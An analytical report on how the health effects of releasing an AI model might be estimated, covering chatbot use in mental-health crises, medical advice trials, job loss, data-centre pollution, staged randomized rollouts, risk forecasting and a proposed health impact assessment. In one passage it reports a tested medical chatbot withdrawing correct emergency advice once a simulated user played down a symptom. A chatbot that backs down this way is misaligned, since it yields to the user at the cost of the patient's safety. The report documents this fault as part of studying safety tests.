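Averages can hide severe harm to a small share of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so these shares correspond to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

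These figures indicate how many people in distress may be talking to ChatGPT, but they don't measure how many it has made worse. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some may have got help because the chatbot directed them to a crisis line. The counts are also uncertain, as OpenAI says, because detecting rare events produces false alarms. If its system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand (a hypothetical rate), that would add 800,000 people to the count.

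Families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of young users. Parikh and colleagues cite one such case, against the maker of Character.AI, which the parties settled in January 2026. Individual cases can show that a harmful mechanism exists but not how often it causes harm, and the trials described above were far too small to find out. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, there would be about an 80% chance that a trial of 2,000 people included no cases. At the same rate, 80,000 of 800 million users would be harmed.

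### Health advice and treatment

AI could improve health most directly by helping people recognise an illness and get the right treatment. The models themselves are good at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general practitioners and general physicians, who could look things up. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80%, about 1.7 times the doctors' rate.

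The cases were simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish outcomes for patients, though Microsoft plans a hospital study. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that specialists, whom the researchers didn't test, would normally handle such hard cases. So the comparison probably exaggerates the system's advantage over the care those patients would get, though it may be fairer for patients who can only see a generalist. Much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, so general-purpose models have been gaining the same skill.

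A correct diagnosis helps only if the patient reaches it and acts on it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong and what they should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some were assigned a chatbot, while the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

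| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without an assigned chatbot | Significantly better than chatbot users | About the same as chatbot users |

The conversations explain part of the gap. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the person left important information out of their opening message. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but people often failed to pick it out from the wrong suggestions. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

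The trial tested older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), and today's are much better at medicine. They may also be better at drawing out what a worried person forgets to mention, but Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how real people would do. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. The trial suggests that in 2024 using a chatbot instead of a search engine made almost no difference to how well people chose what to do, but it doesn't show whether that is still true in 2026.

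Trials with real patients have so far tested AI inside clinics. The largest considered here took place in 16 primary care centres in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave about half of 103 clinicians an AI assistant that commented on their notes, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

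The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which shows how little can be learned from about 200 failures. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They did find better notes and more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, and independent reviewers linked no serious harm to the assistant.

As in Bean and colleagues' trial, good advice often went unused. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised its most serious alert, and rated about 92% of its advice as safe and appropriate or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases. The reviewers judged most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Better models might therefore improve health less than their test scores suggest, unless people also learn when to trust them.

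Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, involved 2,069 patients about to see a specialist. Those who first gave their history to a chatbot had consultations 29% shorter than those who didn't (3.1 minutes instead of 4.4), and found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Shorter consultations could let a crowded hospital treat more people. But the reported results concern time and satisfaction, and a shorter consultation isn't obviously better for the patient.

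Ambient exposure to AI has a longer history in health care, mostly through older, narrower systems. Parikh and colleagues cite an algorithm trained on past medical spending that underestimated how ill Black patients were. They also cite evidence that AI can improve how emergency departments prioritise patients. Health services are now starting to use general-purpose models for the same work, which may bring similar gains and biases.

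AI also affects what people read about health. In experiments, AI-written arguments have changed opinions about as much as human-written ones. Parikh and colleagues point out that most such experiments involve one task and a short period, which they compare to studying diet by observing a single meal. Several further steps would also have to follow before a changed opinion about vaccines led to a case of measles.

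### Work and income

There is good evidence that unemployment harms health, but the evidence on how AI affects employment is disputed. In 2011 David Roelfs and colleagues combined 42 studies and found that unemployed people had a 63% higher risk of death than employed people, after adjustment for age and other factors. Part of this difference arises because illness causes people to lose their jobs. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter reduced this problem in a 2009 study of long-serving men who had lost jobs at shrinking firms in Pennsylvania, where poor health was unlikely to be the reason. The men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later.

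The evidence on whether AI causes unemployment is more mixed. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024. Models have become far more capable since then, so neither result is a good guide to the present.

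These two bodies of research are hard to combine. The strongest health evidence is about middle-aged men who lost jobs they had held for years, while the clearest sign of an AI effect is among young people whom employers may never have hired. A 23-year-old who takes a worse job or goes back to university may suffer much less than a steelworker laid off at 45, or may carry the disadvantage for longer. None of these researchers measured AI's effect on health, and multiplying a 13% fall in employment by a 63% higher risk of death would give an almost meaningless estimate.

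AI will also make some workers healthier if it raises wages or takes over dangerous and exhausting tasks. The research on wages used in the San Francisco assessment suggests that higher incomes help poorer families most. The effect on a population would depend on who gained, who lost, and how well unemployment benefits and health insurance protected those who lost. Much of that is up to employers and governments. It would be very hard to attribute a share of the effect to one model, since an employer who hires fewer trainees is usually responding to what AI in general can do.

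### Pollution from data centres

The health effects of data centres are the easiest to estimate in numbers, because the estimates can draw on the same kind of air pollution research as the Barcelona study. Data centres get some of their electricity from power plants that burn coal or gas, and they keep diesel generators for emergencies. These power plants and generators release fine particles and gases that contribute to asthma, heart disease and early death.

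In *The Unpaid Toll* (December 2024), Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues estimated the health damage from air pollution caused by data centres in the United States. They first estimated emissions from power plants, generators and equipment manufacturing. They then used COBRA, a US Environmental Protection Agency model that estimates how pollution spreads between counties, applies exposure-response functions to the people living there, and puts a dollar value on the resulting illness and deaths. They calculated that in 2030 American data centres could cause about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms and 1,300 early deaths, at a cost of more than $20 billion. The burden per household could be 200 times higher in the worst-affected communities, which tend to be poorer, than in the least affected.

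The direction of this effect is hardly in doubt, but its size depends on several assumptions:

- The totals cover all data centres, including those that store photographs or stream films, so AI is responsible for only part of them.
- They rest on forecasts of electricity demand and of how clean the power supply will be. More wind or solar power would reduce the harm, and more gas turbines would increase it.
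- Someone has to decide how much of a power plant's pollution to assign to each customer. Dividing it in proportion to use can give a very different answer from estimating which plants run harder because of a new data centre.
- Data centres rarely publish how much their generators run. For those in Virginia, the researchers assumed emissions at 10% of the permitted level.
- COBRA is a screening tool that simplifies how pollution moves and reacts in the air. It also inherits the uncertainty in the exposure-response functions for fine particles.

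Air pollution from the electricity AI uses can be linked in part to a particular model, unlike most effects of AI. Han, Ren and colleagues estimated that training a model the size of Llama 3.1 could produce as much air pollution as more than 10,000 round trips by car between Los Angeles and New York. A developer knows how much electricity a training run used and where. The pollution from later use is harder to assign because when users switch from a rival's product, some of its electricity demand moves with them. Training pollution occurs before the release decision, so a health impact assessment would be more useful when a company chooses a site for a data centre or signs a contract for power.

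### The pathways compared

The ratings below are judgements. "Moderate" means at least one randomised trial, or an established model, supports some effect or rules out a large one. "Weak" means the claim relies on correlations, individual cases or links that nobody has tested together. The table leaves out deliberate misuse, such as help with biological weapons, which existing reviews examine.

| Pathway | Evidence | Likely direction | Groups most affected | Traceable to one model? |
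|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use and loneliness | Moderate for a small short-term effect; weak for any resulting illness | Slightly harmful | Long-standing users | No; the best trial blocked AI assistants as a group |
| Companion features and attachment | Moderate for attachment; no clear effect on health over four weeks | Uncertain, with possible harm to a minority | People who use AI for emotional support; teenagers are little studied | Yes, by comparing versions of a product |
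| Suicidal or psychotic crises | Weak: company estimates and individual cases | Harmful for some, perhaps helpful for others | People with severe mental illness, and isolated young people | Partly, from individual conversations |
| Health advice to the public | Moderate, but from older models and written scenarios | Uncertain; no gain over ordinary searching in the main trial | People with little access to a doctor | Yes, in trials with real users |
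| AI used by clinicians | Moderate: better records and plans, no proven gain in health | Probably slightly beneficial | Patients in understaffed clinics | Yes, where a clinic uses one known system |
| Health information and institutional decisions | Weak for health outcomes; biases are well documented in some older systems | Mixed | People whom the data misrepresent, including those who never use AI | Rarely |
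| Work and income | Strong that job loss harms health; weak that AI has caused much of it | Mixed; harmful for those who lose work | Young workers in exposed occupations | No, only to AI as a whole |
| Data centre pollution | Moderate: established model, uncertain inputs | Harmful | People living downwind of power plants and generators, often poorer | Partly, for training; less so for later use |

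## Can the health effects of a model be estimated before release?

Developers can roughly estimate some health effects before release, mostly by comparing two versions of the same product. For most pathways linking AI to health, nobody can yet predict whether the effect will be good or bad. Some obstacles are research gaps that time and money could close, but others result from the nature of general-purpose models and would remain even with much better data.

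### No exposure-response functions

The potential impact fraction needs an exposure-response function, and there isn't one for AI use. Parikh and colleagues say the relationship is unknown and may not run in one direction, since moderate use could help people while extreme use could harm them. It is also unclear what counts as a dose. If researchers record only time, someone who spends an hour a day fixing spreadsheets with a chatbot has the same exposure as someone who spends that hour discussing their divorce with it. Parikh and colleagues suggest recording a person's access to AI, which tools they use, how intensively, for what purpose, and how much they depend on them.

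The closest thing to an exposure-response curve comes from the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which varied the model's friendliness as the dose. The clearest curves are for attachment and appeal, which aren't illnesses. For emotional health, they found no difference between friendly and cold versions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. An assessor could use this result to rule out a large average effect over four weeks, but not over a year.

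Existing trials also include few heavy users. Participants in the experiment by Fang and colleagues averaged about five minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Even a perfect dose-response curve from those data would be of little use for estimating the effects on someone who talks to a companion for three hours every night.

### A product that keeps changing

Parikh and colleagues outline a study of whether long-term chatbot use causes depression in teenagers. It would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds never diagnosed with depression, track their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs, and count new depressive episodes. One difficulty is that the chatbot would change during the study.

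These changes can affect what researchers are studying. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that behaviour aimed at building a relationship with the user rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. An estimate from a 2023 model could therefore be wrong for a 2025 model, even if the original study was excellent.

An update may itself also affect health. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) points out that changes to a companion system may affect users differently, depending on the kind of relationship and how the change happens. A company that replaces a model should therefore count the loss of the old one among the effects of the release.

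The product also differs between users on the same day. Most methods for estimating causal effects rely on the "stable unit treatment value assumption", which requires the treatment to be essentially the same for everyone who gets it. Parikh and colleagues argue that chatbots break this assumption because they adapt to each person, a problem known as multiple versions of a treatment. For example, a chatbot might encourage one lonely man to ring his sister, but agree with another that his family doesn't deserve him. A trial would average the two effects, and that average could be wrong for a population with a different mix of users.

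### Effects on people who don't use it

The same assumption also requires that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect interference. Parikh and colleagues give the example of algorithms that learn from one person's behaviour and then change what that person's friends see.

Interference can make a trial understate harm. Suppose people who get a chatbot call their friends less and become two points lonelier on a loneliness scale. Their friends, who are in the control group, receive fewer calls and become one point lonelier. The measured difference would be one point, although the chatbot had made both groups lonelier. Benefits can spread in the same way, for instance when a user passes good medical advice to a parent.

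### Uses nobody has foreseen

Records of how people use the current model are a reasonable guide to how they will use the next one, at least at first. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which found that practical guidance, information and writing made up about three-quarters of use, and that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

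Such records can't show uses that an older model couldn't support. If a new model can hold a natural spoken conversation for hours, people may use it to care for a confused grandparent, and the old logs would contain no sign of that use. An assessor can imagine scenarios and estimate how many people each might affect, but can't put a meaningful probability on uses that nobody has thought of.

### Rival products

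A developer that knew how its model affected health would still need to estimate the marginal effect of releasing it, which depends on what people would do without the release. If most of the people who would use a new companion feature already use a similar one, most of the harm or benefit will happen whether or not the feature is released.

### An invented companionship feature

Suppose a company plans to add a companionship feature to its chatbot. All the figures here are invented. The feature would reach 50 million adults, of whom 4%, or 2 million, would become heavy users. In a normal year, 5% of those heavy users, or 100,000 people, would have a depressive episode even without the feature. The relative risk from heavy use is between 0.9 and 1.3.

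A relative risk below 1, meaning a benefit, is possible. In the trial reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over a semester among people who had a wellbeing app called Flourish than among those who didn't. But the app was designed to improve wellbeing and seemed to work mainly by increasing good feelings, so a feature designed to keep people talking might not have the same effect.

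| Relative risk | Change in yearly cases if no heavy user would have used a rival | Change if 70% would have used a rival anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10,000 fewer | 3,000 fewer |
| 1.0 | None | None |
| 1.1 | 10,000 more | 3,000 more |
| 1.3 | 30,000 more | 9,000 more |

The company can't decide whether to launch based on this range alone, because the feature might prevent depression or cause it. The middle of the range is a best estimate only if there is evidence that values near the middle are more likely.

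The calculation is still useful because it puts an upper limit on the harm. Under its assumptions, at most about one heavy user in 67 would have an extra episode. It also shows that the relative risk is the first thing to study, because only the relative risk determines whether the feature does harm or good. Halving the number of heavy users would just halve every figure in the table.

The company can also use the calculation to judge a safeguard. Suppose a daily time limit would cut heavy use by a quarter, without anyone switching to a rival. The limit would prevent 7,500 cases if the relative risk were 1.3, but result in 2,500 more if the relative risk were 0.9. A company that thought these two extremes equally likely would have a good reason to adopt the limit, provided it cost little and users didn't mind it much.

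The last column uses the same relative risk for the rival product as for the new feature. If the rival's relative risk were 1.3 and the new feature's were 1.1, the 1.4 million people who switched would have 14,000 fewer episodes, and the 600,000 who would otherwise have used neither product would have 3,000 more. The launch would then prevent a net 11,000 episodes a year, even though the feature itself causes depression. But if the launch led rivals to copy the feature, the harm could be larger than any figure in the table.

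A company also has more reason to exaggerate the 70% than any other figure, which is an argument for California's stricter rule about rival models. An honest assessment would report both the marginal effect, which is more relevant to a single company's decision, and the total effect, which is more relevant to a regulator who can set rules for every company.

### Testing with simulated users

Developers can test a model before release by having another AI system play a user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes a test called SIM-VAIL, which combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six kinds of conversational aim to make 30 simulated users. These users talked repeatedly to nine chatbots, and automated judges scored the risks as each conversation developed. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote cases about teenagers. The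 researchers then varied the simulated teenager's behaviour while keeping the case details the same, to see how the behaviour changed the chatbot's response.

Such tests can find specific faults. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical chatbots that people reach through WhatsApp. In one conversation, a chatbot correctly told the simulated user to seek emergency care, but withdrew the advice when the user played down the symptom without giving new medical information. Real patients also play down symptoms. A developer that finds the fault before launch can try to fix it and repeat the test.

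But simulated users can't become ill, and like the tests in system cards, these tests don't show what real people do next or how often such situations arise. SIM-VAIL warns that its simulated users aren't calibrated copies of real patients, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients poorly predicted how real people used medical chatbots. The tests are best for comparing versions of a model and checking one link in a causal pathway, but they can't provide the relative risk in the companionship example.

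### Short trials and the problem of rare outcomes

A randomised trial with real people can measure mood, loneliness, sleep or attachment within a few weeks, but it needs to last longer than one session. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only four points. A company that tested only first impressions would overestimate how much people liked the friendlier version and miss the attachment that developed later.

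*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the same model version throughout a trial and checking whether participants follow their instructions. It also proposes requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. Zhao and colleagues' finding that people became less lonely when they gave up AI had a p-value of 0.028, so it would not meet this standard. They also chose their sample size to detect effects about three times as large as the one they found. In trials too small to reliably detect an effect, estimates that barely reach significance are often too high, so a larger trial might well find a smaller effect.

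Illnesses are harder to study than moods because most participants never get them. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 0.05 level, each of two equal groups needs approximately this many people:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who would have the illness without the product, and p₂ is the share who would have it with the product. The table applies the formula to the companionship feature, using a relative risk of 1.3 for depression, and to a hypothetical rarer crisis, such as a first psychotic episode.

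| Outcome | Without the feature | With the feature | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression in a year, heavy users only | 5% | 6.5% | 3,800 |
| Depression in four weeks, heavy users only | 0.38% | 0.5% | 52,000 |
| Rare crisis in a year, all users | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| Depression in a year, everyone offered the feature, rivals available | 5% | 5.018% | 23 million |

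The last row is the most discouraging because only 4% of the people offered the feature become heavy users, and most of those would have used a rival anyway, so the average effect is tiny. Detecting it would take 46 million people across the two groups, almost everyone the feature was going to reach. A launch could cause 9,000 extra depressive episodes a year, and the company would have great difficulty detecting them this way.

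Choosing participants who are likely to become heavy users would greatly reduce the number of people needed. If 40% of participants became heavy users instead of 4%, the average effect would be ten times as large and each group would need about 230,000 people. The company could also measure symptoms on a scale instead of counting diagnoses, so that every participant provides information, even those who feel only slightly worse. The assessor would still have to estimate how much illness a small rise in symptoms leads to.

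### Releasing to randomly chosen groups first

Many companies already release products in stages. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends releasing first to a small, selected group, partly because this gives more time to find problems and limits the harm they do. But selected customers differ from everyone else, so comparing their health with other people's would show little about the model's effects. If a company chose the first users by lottery instead, the people still waiting would form a fair comparison group, at little extra cost.

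Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, did something similar with an AI tool that checks clinicians' decisions. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), it randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. The tool ran silently for the others, so Penda could see when it would have raised an alert. The rollout also showed that slow computer systems often delayed the tool's feedback, a problem that earlier testing had missed.

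For a social product, it may be better to choose whole towns or colleges, so that the results include effects on friends and other non-users. Facebook, for example, opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines the opening dates for 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. It estimates that Facebook's arrival raised the share of students with depression by two percentage points, from a baseline of 25%, and that the effect grew with longer exposure.

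Facebook didn't randomize the order in which colleges got access, so Braghieri and colleagues had to assume that mental health at different colleges would otherwise have followed similar trends. They give good reasons for this assumption, but it would have mattered much less if Facebook had used a lottery. Their study also appeared 18 years after the first college got access. A company that planned its release as an experiment could have an answer within a year or two.

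An AI release would probably have a smaller effect than Facebook's arrival did, because Facebook had few close substitutes at the time. Assigning whole communities rather than individuals also requires more people, because neighbours tend to resemble one another. If each town supplied 1,000 participants and differences between towns accounted for 1% of the variation in their health (again, invented figures), the trial would need about 11 times as many people as one that assigned individuals.

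A company deciding whether to release one more model needs a trial whose comparison group is free to use rival models, because the difference between the groups is then the marginal effect of the release. Guidelines for AI trials usually treat the use of another model in the comparison group as a flaw. It is one if the trial aims to compare AI with no AI, as Zhao and colleagues' trial did.

Staged release also raises an ethical problem. *Beyond ATE* (2025) describes a conflict between learning as much as possible from an experiment and treating the people in it as well as possible. If early results suggest that a feature is harmful, continuing the trial gives a more precise answer but harms more people. The company should therefore decide in advance what result would make it stop, and have someone outside the product team check for it. It should also tell people that they are part of an experiment.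 Still, a staged release harms fewer people than a launch to everyone at once, and is more likely to reveal the harm. A company can't stage the release of published weights, because it can't control who gets a copy.

### Asking forecasters

Before launch, a company will have no direct evidence about some unknowns, such as how many people will become heavy users or switch from a rival. It can use the Delphi method to get a range of estimates that others can criticise.

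Expertise doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of forecasts for a trial that tested whether chatbots helped novices with laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with chatbots would complete the main tasks, but only 5% did. "Superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, came closer than virologists, although the groups were small. An HIA panel of only psychiatrists could similarly misjudge how ordinary people will use a companion feature.

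AI systems can now produce forecasts cheaply. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. A release decision depends on a conditional forecast, because the company needs to know how depression rates would differ depending on whether it launches the feature. Companies could learn whose forecasts to trust by first asking forecasters about outcomes that can be checked within months, such as how much people use the feature.

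### Rare catastrophes

Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a release made it easier to cause an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, each of whom would lose 30 years of healthy life, for a total loss of 3 million DALYs. The expected loss would be 30,000 DALYs a year if the release raised the yearly probability of such an epidemic by one percentage point, but only 300 a year if it raised it by 0.01 percentage points.

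For comparison, suppose each extra depressive episode in the companionship example accounted for 0.2 DALYs. The 9,000 extra episodes would then add up to 1,800 DALYs a year. The epidemic risk would outweigh the depression if the release raised the yearly probability of an epidemic by more than 0.06 percentage points, but nobody can estimate that probability precisely enough to tell whether it would.

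The best-known forecasts show the difficulty of making such estimates. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. In one scenario, safeguards lowered the forecast risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

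The later survey by Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks causing at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% at first and 0.2% after forecasters learned the result of the laboratory trial. The middle half of the initial estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, which gives an expected loss of 150 to 30,000 DALYs a year for an epidemic causing a loss of 3 million DALYs. These figures describe the risk to the whole world, and a single release would be responsible for only part of it.

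Forecasts of other AI catastrophes vary widely too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while estimates from four AI models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

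Survey results differ partly because surveys define catastrophe differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. But their examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

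Experience corrects such forecasts very slowly. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would do little to show which figure was right. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number when the question is too complicated to think through. That is a fair criticism of a number offered without reasons. A structured survey at least shows how much informed people disagree, but its median is a poor input to a health calculation.

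### Thresholds or averages?

The alternative is a threshold, where a developer decides in advance not to release a model with a certain dangerous capability unless specified safeguards work, whatever the model's benefits. The developer can test for the capability before release without estimating the yearly probability of an epidemic. A threshold is also harder to manipulate than such an estimate. A team that wants to launch could cut the expected harm a hundredfold by changing an assumed probability from 0.1% to 0.001%, and nobody could prove the team wrong. A threshold also prevents the developer from offsetting a small chance of an irreversible disaster against many small benefits, which many people would reject even if the expected net benefit were positive.

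Supporters of averages reply that a threshold still depends on a probability but leaves it unstated, because deciding which capability is too dangerous requires judging how likely it is to lead to harm. A threshold set too low could also delay a model that helps doctors treat patients, and the harm to those patients counts too. Test results can also mislead. Most forecasters in the 2025 survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test only after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. In the laboratory trial that summer, people with chatbots did no better than people with only the internet. A threshold based on the written test alone would have treated the danger as more immediate than the trial suggested, although models have improved a lot since then.

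The reply shows that thresholds need good reasons and regular revision, but not that each release needs its own estimate of expected DALYs. Experts can use uncertain forecasts to set a cautious threshold once and revise it when better evidence appears, instead of arguing over a tiny probability days before every launch. Averages are more suitable for ordinary effects, where harms and benefits are both fairly common and the company can correct its mistakes, as long as the assessment also shows who is harmed.

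### Which effects can be quantified?

Developers can already estimate pollution from training if they know the site and the power supply. With trials of a few thousand people, they could also measure how two versions of a product differ in their effects on attachment, loneliness, symptoms of depression, or people's choices about when to see a doctor. The trials would cover weeks, not years, and would estimate the difference between versions more reliably than the effect of the whole product.

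Before release, an assessor can at best rank most other effects, such as illness that results from loneliness, lost work and income, changes in health information, and long-term dependence among teenagers. The assessor can compare how many people each effect might reach, how severe and reversible the harm would be, and how strong the evidence is for each link. Psychotic and suicidal crises can also only be ranked, because simulated users can reveal dangerous responses but ordinary trials are too small to show how often real people are harmed. A scenario like the companionship example can help with the ranking, provided its range is not treated as a forecast.

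HIA arithmetic doesn't suit epidemics, loss of control over a model, or other rare catastrophes. An assessment should list these separately from the DALY total, with the threshold that applies and the evidence that the safeguards work.

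## How would a health impact assessment of an AI release be run?

No developer or government appears to have published an HIA of a frontier model release, so the procedure described here is a proposal. It adapts ordinary HIA practice and borrows from existing laws and a few published ideas about assessing AI.

The most similar published proposal comes from Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026), three researchers in mental health and AI. In *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, they argue that popular chatbots should count as high-risk products, like medical devices, and that scientists should evaluate them for harm to public health before release. They also want an independent public body to judge safety, and a public register where users, relatives and health professionals could report harm. But they don't explain which effects the evaluators would study, how much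 time the evaluators would have, or how a company would have to respond to the results. They also exaggerate when they write that the EU's AI Act leaves commercial chatbots unregulated. The Code of Practice covers risks to public mental health, at least when those risks count as systemic.

California has already passed a law requiring part of such an assessment. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. From July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified one (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The assessment must cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too.

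Adam's Law is a better model for an HIA than SB 53 because it covers changes to the chatbot people use, not only changes to the underlying model. But it doesn't cover adults, people who don't use chatbots, or mild harm to large numbers of children. The public will also see little of the results. According to CalMatters' record of the bill (2026), earlier versions would have required an annual assessment and an annual public report from the state's Attorney General. Under the final version, the Attorney General can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

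### A full assessment and a short supplement

A comprehensive HIA can take more than a year, but developers change their products every few months. Environmental planners have dealt with a similar problem through strategic environmental assessment, which the EU has required for many public plans since the early 2000s. For example, a government might assess a national plan for offshore wind farms, including the combined effect of all the farms on seabirds. Those who later assess each farm can then reuse that work and concentrate on the site.

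An AI version could work the same way. Every two years or so, assessors would carry out a full HIA of a class of products, such as general-purpose chatbots open to the public. They would then write a short supplement for each important release, covering only what it changes.

| | Full assessment of the class | Supplement for one release |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 to 12 months | Up to 30 days |
| Pathways | All of them, including jobs, health information and data centres | Those that the release could change |
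| Evidence | Literature review, surveys, usage data from several companies, new trials | The full assessment, tests comparing the old and new versions, the developer's forecasts |
| Comparison | A future with less use of such products, or with different safeguards | The current version, a modified release, and rival products |
| Participation | Surveys, workshops and a public consultation | A standing panel of users and non-users |
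| Main result | Baseline figures, standard tests, advice to governments and the industry | Recommendations to one developer |

This division also deals with effects that no single developer controls. An assessor can't say much about how one chatbot update will affect unemployment, but can study how chatbots in general are changing entry-level work. The full assessment would report that finding to governments, which can act on it.

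The standing list of pathways could start from the eight compared earlier, from loneliness to air pollution. It should also include concerns that specialists might overlook. One way to find these is to follow Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), who built the list of risks in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* from focus groups with public health professionals and people who had experienced the health issues in question. *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure* recommends checking any chatbot built for public health against a structured list of risks before release. The same check would be useful for chatbots that were not designed for health but are used for it.

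Reused assessments go out of date, a weakness that Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) call "evidence decay" in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment*. Their report advises NICE, the body that recommends treatments to the health service in England, on how to assess AI. It recommends tying each piece of guidance to a particular version, configuration and use of a system, and deciding in advance which changes would require a review.

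The same rule would suit the full HIA. Assessors should also compare each new release with the version the full assessment covered, not just with the previous release. Suppose a 10% rise in average daily use requires a supplement, and ten successive updates each raise use by 3%. No single update would require a supplement, but together they would raise use by about 34%.

### Which releases would need a supplement?

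Most updates fix faults or make small improvements, and assessing all of them would waste everyone's time. A supplement would be necessary if a release did any of the following:

- opened the product to a new group, such as younger teenagers or speakers of a language in which nobody had tested it;
- added or strengthened memory, a natural voice, a companion mode, or a noticeably warmer personality;
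- added a health function, such as reading medical records or advising on medication;
- was likely to increase the number of users or heavy users by a quarter, for example because a phone maker planned to install it on every new phone;
- withdrew a model or feature to which many users had become attached;
- published the weights of a model capable of any of these uses.

The 25% figure is arbitrary, and assessors should revise it in the full assessment as evidence improves. A fixed trigger is still better than a net score, which a product team could adjust until its launch passed.

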